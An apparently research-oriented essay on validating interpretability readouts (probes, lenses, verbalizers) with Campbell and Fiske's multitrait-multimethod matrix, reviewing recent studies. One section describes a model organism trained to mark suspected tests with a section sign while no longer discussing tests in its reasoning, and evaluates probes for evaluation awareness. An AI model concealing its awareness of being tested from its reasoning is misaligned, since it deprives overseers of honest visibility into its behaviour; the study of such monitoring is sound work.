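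Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

1. Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between scores that share neither trait nor method.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods measure them.

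The first criterion concerns convergent evidence, and the rest concern discriminant evidence. A 1937 study that measured hunger and thirst in rats with both an activity wheel and an obstruction box shows how the method can affect scores more than the trait does. On the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87, about as highly as repeated wheel measurements of hunger (0.83) or of thirst (0.92). Hunger measured on the wheel correlated only 0.48 with hunger measured in the box. The wheel may mostly have measured how active each rat was. In the typical matrix that Campbell and Fiske collected, the method accounted for more of the variance than the trait did.

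### Filling the matrix with readouts

Suppose an auditor wants to validate tools that detect anger in users' messages. The matrix needs a related concept, such as threats, and an unrelated one, such as medicine. Scores for anger and medicine should have a correlation near zero. Threats provide a harder test, because a tool that can tell anger from medicine may still confuse anger with threats. Campbell and Fiske point out that a matrix can distinguish a trait only from the other traits in it, so no choice of concepts is complete.

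Each tool then has to produce a number for each concept on each message. For a probe, this can be the score before any cut-off. For a lens, it can be the log of the total probability it assigns to a list of words for the concept. For a verbalizer, it can be the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" when the auditor asks whether the writer is angry. All the tools should read the same target model on the same messages, and the auditor should choose layers, word lists and questions using other data.

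The messages have to vary on every concept. If hardly any of them concern medicine, correlations involving medicine will be low however good the tools are. Every tool should also score every concept. An auditor who used probes for anger and threats but a lens for medicine might find that anger and threat scores correlate only because probes produced both.

Two probes trained on the same dataset are nearly the same method. A logistic regression and a small neural network trained on the same labelled messages will learn the same annotators' mistakes and accidental cues, so their agreement is more a sign of reliability than of validity. A second probe would be more independent if it were trained on messages from a different source, labelled by different people. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens also have much in common if they use the same word list, since both end with the model's unembedding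 matrix.

Shared data can also make scores for different concepts correlate. Campbell and Fiske describe a personality inventory that counted the same answer towards several traits, which gave the traits' scores correlated errors. Training the anger, threat and medicine probes on the same messages could correlate their errors too, so each probe should have its own training set.

An intervention can serve as another method. For each message, the auditor removes the anger direction from the activations and records how much the model's probability of apologising falls. This score can enter the matrix beside the others. It adds more independent evidence than another probe would, because it measures the model's behaviour. But the direction should not come from a probe already in the matrix. Some messages will also show no effect because the model would not have apologised anyway.

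### A worked example with invented numbers

All the values in this table are invented, and a real matrix would be less regular. P, L and V stand for probe, lens and verbalizer, and A, T and M stand for anger, threat and medicine. Reliabilities are in brackets.

| | PA | PT | PM | LA | LT | LM | VA | VT | VM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | (0.80) | | | | | | | | |
| PT | 0.60 | (0.80) | | | | | | | |
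| PM | 0.60 | 0.60 | (0.80) | | | | | | |
| LA | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 | (0.80) | | | | | |
| LT | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.60 | (0.80) | | | | |
| LM | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 | (0.80) | | | |
| VA | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 | (0.50) | | |
| VT | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.60 | (0.50) | |
| VM | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 | (0.50) |

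The tools converge, since scores for the same concept correlate 0.45 across tools, well above the 0.20 between scores that share neither concept nor tool. But different concepts correlate 0.60 within a tool, so the probe's anger score predicts its own medicine score better than it predicts the lens's anger score. Sharing a concept raises the correlation by 0.25 over the 0.20 baseline, while sharing a tool raises it by 0.40, so method variance dominates.

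The correlations among the concepts follow the same pattern in every tool, as the last criterion requires, but the pattern is suspicious. Anger should correlate more strongly with threats than with medicine, but it doesn't in any tool.

An auditor who published only the 0.45 would have a result that looked respectable. With the whole matrix, the auditor knows to look for whatever raises all of a tool's scores together, such as the length of the message. If the matrix showed no convergence, the auditor would instead need to investigate whether neither tool measures the concept, only one does, or the concept is really two different things. For example, the probe could be detecting the user's anger while the lens detects the model's readiness to write angry words.

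### Correcting for unreliable scores

Random error lowers correlations, so two tools may agree poorly just because one of them is noisy. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. For the probe and the verbalizer,

$$\frac{0.45}{\sqrt{0.80\times 0.50}} \approx 0.71$$

This estimates how strongly the two tools' scores would correlate if neither contained random error. The correction raises the correlation substantially, but the correlations within each tool need correcting too. The probe's 0.60 becomes 0.60/0.80, or 0.75, which is still higher than 0.71.

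The correction raises the verbalizer's 0.60 to 0.60/0.50, or 1.20, which is impossible for a correlation. The formula assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent, and here they can't be. Perhaps the verbalizer reads some messages too strongly on one run and scores all three concepts too high. Two tools can also share errors, for instance if both were trained on the same mislabelled messages, and then 0.71 would be too high. The correction also does not remove systematic bias, because it treats a bias that recurs at every repetition as reliable variance.

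The result depends on what the tester repeats when estimating reliability. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with different stories. They had language models write about two million stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as pursuing a goal sincerely and exploiting its reward system. For each pair, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on one side's stories from the average on the other's. With 1,000 stories per side, directions computed from separate halves of the stories had a cosine similarity of 0.994 to 0.995.

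Classifying stories required far fewer examples than finding a stable direction. With eight stories per side, the directions separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model, but two directions from separate samples of that size had a similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the median AUROC was 0.985 to 0.997 and the similarity was 0.91 to 0.93. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that another sample would give the same direction.

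Conversely, two rather different directions can rank texts in almost the same order. The cosine between two directions therefore can't replace the reliability in the matrix, which the tester calculates by scoring the same texts with both directions and correlating the scores.

Scherbakov and colleagues also put the stories into five prompt formats and found average similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 on Qwen3-8B. Both sides of a pair had the same format, so most of its effect cancelled in the subtraction. Wording had a larger effect in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, where directions for evaluation awareness were nearly identical on new tasks but had a similarity of only 0.37 when the prompts were reworded. In that experiment, the wording was itself the contrast, since one prompt described the situation as a test and the other as real use.

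In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Valentin Noël shows that this dependence can reverse the result of a comparison between models. Earlier studies had measured how well such a direction separates test items from real requests to find out whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Noël computed this score for four Qwen2.5 models and correlated it with the logarithm of model size. Three pairs of prompts, which differed only in how they described deployment, gave correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Of all 36 pairs, 21 gave positive correlations and 15 gave negative ones.

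Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trend for each wording was fairly repeatable across separate halves of the test items. The wording was therefore causing the differences, and only 0.8 percent of the variance in scores came from the model. Noël analysed this with generalizability theory, an extension of reliability that separates the effects of the choices in a measurement:

$$G=\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}}+\dfrac{V_{\text{wording}}}{k}+\dfrac{V_{\text{item}}}{n}+\dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{kn}}$$

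Here $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance between models, $V_{\text{wording}}$ measures how differently the models respond to different wordings, and $V_{\text{item}}$ does the same for test items. $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the remainder, $k$ is the number of wordings and $n$ is the number of blocks of items. The result runs from 0 to 1, and testers conventionally want at least 0.80. With one wording and one block, it was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, and unlimited wordings to 0.541.

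These estimates are rough, and the coefficient varied from 0.012 to 0.263 across three families of models. But adding items can't fix a problem with wording. Noël also wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fitted a published description but differed in details such as which layers and tokens to include. In that analysis, the choice of version accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance. A tester should therefore say what changed between the two measurements used to calculate each reliability, and vary the prompts if the tool is supposed to work across prompts.

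### Where a lens and a probe agree

In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) filled a small part of such a matrix with lens and probe results. They had two models navigate grids of walls and empty cells, reasoning in words before each move. At each token of the reasoning, they measured what they call loudness, the log of the total probability that the Jacobian lens gives to a list of words. They used one list of direction words ("left", "up") and one of words for the grid's contents ("wall").

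They also trained probes to predict which of the four moves the model would choose if it had to answer at that token. On GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe was right 80.0 percent of the time at the 20 tokens in each chain where direction words were loudest. A probe trained and tested on random tokens was right 65.5 percent of the time, and chance is 25 percent. Accuracy rose steadily with the loudness of direction words but showed no consistent trend with the loudness of grid words.

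The trend persisted when Dimofte and colleagues removed all direction words and the two tokens on either side of each, so it does not depend on the loud tokens being the ones where the model writes "left" or "up". They also trained a linear probe to predict whether the goal is to the agent's left or right, a label that doesn't come from the model's own answer. The probe's accuracy rose from 60 percent on the quietest tenth of tokens to 91 percent on the loudest tenth. When they sorted the tokens by grid loudness instead, accuracy changed by at most 2 points.

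The lens was, however, a poor guide to which way the model was going. At the same layer, the move to which the lens gave the highest probability was correct 26.6 percent of the time, compared with 80.0 percent for the linear probe. In that part of the model, the lens favoured "down" at 73 to 88 percent of tokens. The two tools therefore agree on where the model processes direction, but not on which direction it has chosen. An auditor who entered "the model plans to go left" as a concept in the matrix would find almost no agreement between them.

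The study also reports that, across tokens, Jacobian lens and logit lens scores for the same word list correlated between 0.32 and 0.60. Within either lens, the correlation between direction and grid loudness never exceeded 0.062 in absolute value. The lenses easily pass this comparison, which the invented matrix fails. But they share their word lists and the model's unembedding matrix, so some of their agreement is method variance. Linear probes for the contents of the grid were barely better than guessing, so they couldn't provide a more independent check for the second concept. Dimofte and colleagues call the grid results inconclusive.

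### Three tools and a known answer

Tools can also agree with one another and all be wrong, so it helps to have a case where the answer is known. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* built one by training Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. It then trained the model to stop discussing tests in its reasoning but keep producing the sign.

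They fitted every tool on the original model, which had not learned what the sign means, then used each tool to predict whether the trained model would produce the sign. The table gives the AUROC of the best probe, the best lens word list and the best oracle question, all read just before the model starts to reason.

| Benchmark | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
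| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The researchers conclude that none of the tools is reliable. Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because they come from the best version of each tool (out of 10 probes, 22 lens readouts and 18 oracle readouts), chosen by performance on the same benchmarks. BBH is the only benchmark where all three tools do well, but it is also the least informative. Its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

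One direction had a strong steering effect but performed poorly as a probe. On the Triggers benchmark, adding it to the activations raised the share of answers with the sign from 4.8 to 45.7 percent, and subtracting it lowered the share to zero. As a probe on the same benchmark, it had an AUROC of 0.443, slightly worse than guessing. The tests weren't equal, since the steering covered six layers and the probe read only one. Still, if an auditor adds the steering effect to the matrix as another method, it may disagree with the probe.

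The sign is an imperfect standard for scoring the tools. It tended to appear on prompts where the original model had written that it seemed to be answering a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42), but it had almost no correlation with remarks that the request might be intended to evaluate the model (−0.09). On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the original model made remarks of the second kind 14 percent of the time, while the trained model produced the sign only 5 percent of the time. A tool that correctly detected this second kind of suspicion would be marked wrong whenever the sign was absent.

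Because the study tests only one concept and doesn't correlate the tools with each other, it can't separate trait variance from method variance. Two tools that each have an AUROC of 0.7 might be correct on the same prompts or on different ones.

### Correlating across inputs or across concepts

A matrix of readouts should correlate scores across inputs, one concept at a time. Correlating across concepts instead is an easy mistake, and it can give a completely different answer. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) estimated psychological profiles from 5,001 Reddit posts using two methods. One matches words against dictionaries, and the other has GPT-4o pick out psychological patterns. GPT-4o then used each method's findings to fill in questionnaires with 26 scales, such as neuroticism and risk-taking.

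Within a post, the two methods' 26 scores correlated at 0.71 on average. Across posts, the two methods' scores on a single scale correlated at only 0.06 on average and never above 0.12. Harry and colleagues think the methods measure the same traits but are calibrated differently. If that means the scores differ in average or spread, it can't be the whole explanation, because neither affects a correlation.

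More likely, both methods find roughly the same typical profile for everyone. The questionnaires also use different ranges, some from 1 to 5 and others up to 7, and the profile correlation uses unstandardised scores. Correlating one post's profile from the first method with a different post's profile from the second would test this. If those correlations are also near 0.7, the agreement depends little on the individual posts.

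The same thing can happen with readouts. Suppose the probe scores anger, threat and medicine at 8, 5 and 1 for one message and 9, 4 and 2 for another, while the lens scores them at 9, 4 and 2 for the first message and 8, 5 and 1 for the second. Within each message, the two tools' scores correlate at about 0.95. But from the first message to the second, each concept's score changes in opposite directions in the two tools.

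Subtracting each input's average score also changes the matrix. *EviDial* (2026) compared nine symptoms of depression across five protocols. The scores measured whether the material on each person was enough to assess each symptom. Scores for the same symptom correlated 0.738 across protocols, and scores for different symptoms correlated 0.309 within a protocol. After the researchers subtracted each person's average, the correlations fell to 0.620 and −0.069. The 0.309 therefore came largely from differences in people's average scores.

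Centred scores show only which symptoms stand out for a given person. Centring also lowers the correlations between symptoms, because if one symptom is above the person's average, another has to be below it. The correlations depended on the mix of people too. Before centring, different symptoms correlated at 0.51 in the Chinese-language data but only 0.05 in the English-language data. For readouts, a tester could report the matrix with and without centring, and separately for each source of text.

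### Factor models of the matrix

Researchers have long wanted to replace these comparisons with a statistical model that divides each score into parts. The best-known model writes the score for concept $i$ from tool $j$ as

$$s_{ij}=\lambda_{ij}T_i+\gamma_{ij}M_j+e_{ij}$$

where $T_i$ is the concept, $M_j$ is whatever the tool adds to all its scores, $\lambda_{ij}$ and $\gamma_{ij}$ are weights, and $e_{ij}$ is the remainder. The concepts may correlate with one another, and so may the tools. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, report that this model often fails to reach a solution or returns negative variances, which are impossible. It does so even on simulated data constructed to fit it.

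The invented matrix shows one source of trouble. These two solutions both reproduce its correlations of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.20 exactly.

| | Only the concepts correlate | Only the tools correlate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance from the concept | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Share from the tool | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Remainder | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Correlation between concepts | 0.44 | 0 |
| Correlation between tools | 0 | 0.33 |

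The two solutions differ in how they explain the correlation of 0.20 between scores that share neither concept nor tool. It could arise because angry messages also tend to contain threats, or because all three tools respond to long messages. In both solutions, only 0.25 of the variance is specific to a single concept.

Campbell and Fiske found this ambiguity in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used verbal and pictorial questions. One analyst had attributed 61 percent of the systematic variance to a general factor, which could have reflected either workshop experience or skill at multiple-choice tests. They thought the factor could not be interpreted without adding more independent traits and more varied methods.

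Simpler versions of the model are easier to estimate. One assumes that the methods don't correlate, which amounts to choosing the first solution in advance. Others leave out one of the methods or let the residuals of scores from the same method correlate. According to Marsh and colleagues, experts haven't agreed on which is best.

Their alternative is to measure each combination of trait and method several times, use those repetitions to estimate correlations free of measurement error, and then test Campbell and Fiske's comparisons with standard errors. They demonstrated it on school survey data with a sample of 18,047. This approach suits readouts, since a researcher can easily train a probe on several samples, fit a lens on several bodies of text and reword a verbalizer's question. The repetitions have to vary the choices that affect the results. A researcher who trained three probes with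 the same prompt wording would count the effect of that wording as part of the concept.

### Agreement from a shared bias

Tools can agree because they share an error, and the matrix reveals only some of these errors. If every tool gives higher scores to long messages, the correlations between different concepts will rise along with those for the same concept. Comparing the two then shows how much of the agreement is specific to the concept. But if a cue accompanies only one concept, it raises only the correlations for that concept, which is the same pattern that valid tools would produce. All three tools could have used such a cue, the first word of the BBH prompts, so their agreement on that benchmark would not show whether the model believed it was being tested.

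The remedy is to add the suspected cue as a separate concept, which extends Klein's nuisance tests to several tools. For the biographies of surgeons and nurses, each tool would score both occupation and gender. If the probe's occupation score correlates as highly with the lens's gender score as with the lens's occupation score, the tools' agreement on occupation isn't evidence that either one measures occupation.

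A classifier that sees only the text can also enter the matrix as another tool. Suppose the probe and the lens correlate 0.45 with each other and 0.60 with the text classifier. The correlation that remains once the classifier's score is held fixed is

$$\frac{0.45-0.60\times0.60}{1-0.60^2}\approx 0.14$$

Most of the agreement could then come from surface cues. The model may still represent what the classifier detects, but the tools' agreement adds little evidence that it does.

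Verbalizers need particular care because they have their own knowledge and may share the target model's misconceptions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) guarded against a similar problem with language models as judges by using human ratings as its main criterion and having no judge rate models from its own provider. The equivalent for a verbalizer would be to build it from a model in a different family, but it would then need a map between the two models' activations.

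### Earlier matrices in AI research

Researchers have applied Campbell and Fiske's ideas to AI since at least 2022, mostly to systems' outputs. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) gave language models two personality questionnaires. It accepted a trait as distinct if the trait's correlation across questionnaires exceeded its correlations with other traits by more than 0.40 on average. This margin is demanding, but the two questionnaires are similar methods, so high agreement between them partly reflects reliability.

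The instrument tested on 25 models also had a matrix, which compared its scores with those from an established personality questionnaire. The correlations were calculated across models, and 25 models give very imprecise estimates. An observed correlation of 0.40 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.69. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) also correlates results across models, using 56 benchmarks, to test whether benchmarks for the same ability rank models more similarly than benchmarks for different abilities do. Readout researchers can avoid the shortage of models by correlating across inputs within one model, as long as they draw conclusions only about that model.

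*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) arranges nine measures of models' outputs by trait and method. Its table assigns each method to only one trait, so the table alone can't show whether two scores correlate because of the trait or the method. Separating the two requires measuring at least two traits with the same method.

Two other studies come closer to readouts. *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions* (2022) adapted convergent and discriminant tests to the vectors that represent survey questions. The individual numbers in these vectors have no preassigned meaning. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) used a full multitrait-multimethod table within interpretability. But it validated measures for grading explanations and did not compare different tools' scores for concepts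 in a model's activations.

As of early December 2026, no published matrix appears to include scores from probes, lenses and verbalizers for several concepts on the same inputs. The model trained to produce a section sign would be convenient for building one, because all three kinds of tool already run on it. Researchers would need to add a related concept, such as suspicion about the user's intentions, and an unrelated one, such as the language of the prompt. They would then correlate every tool's scores across prompts.
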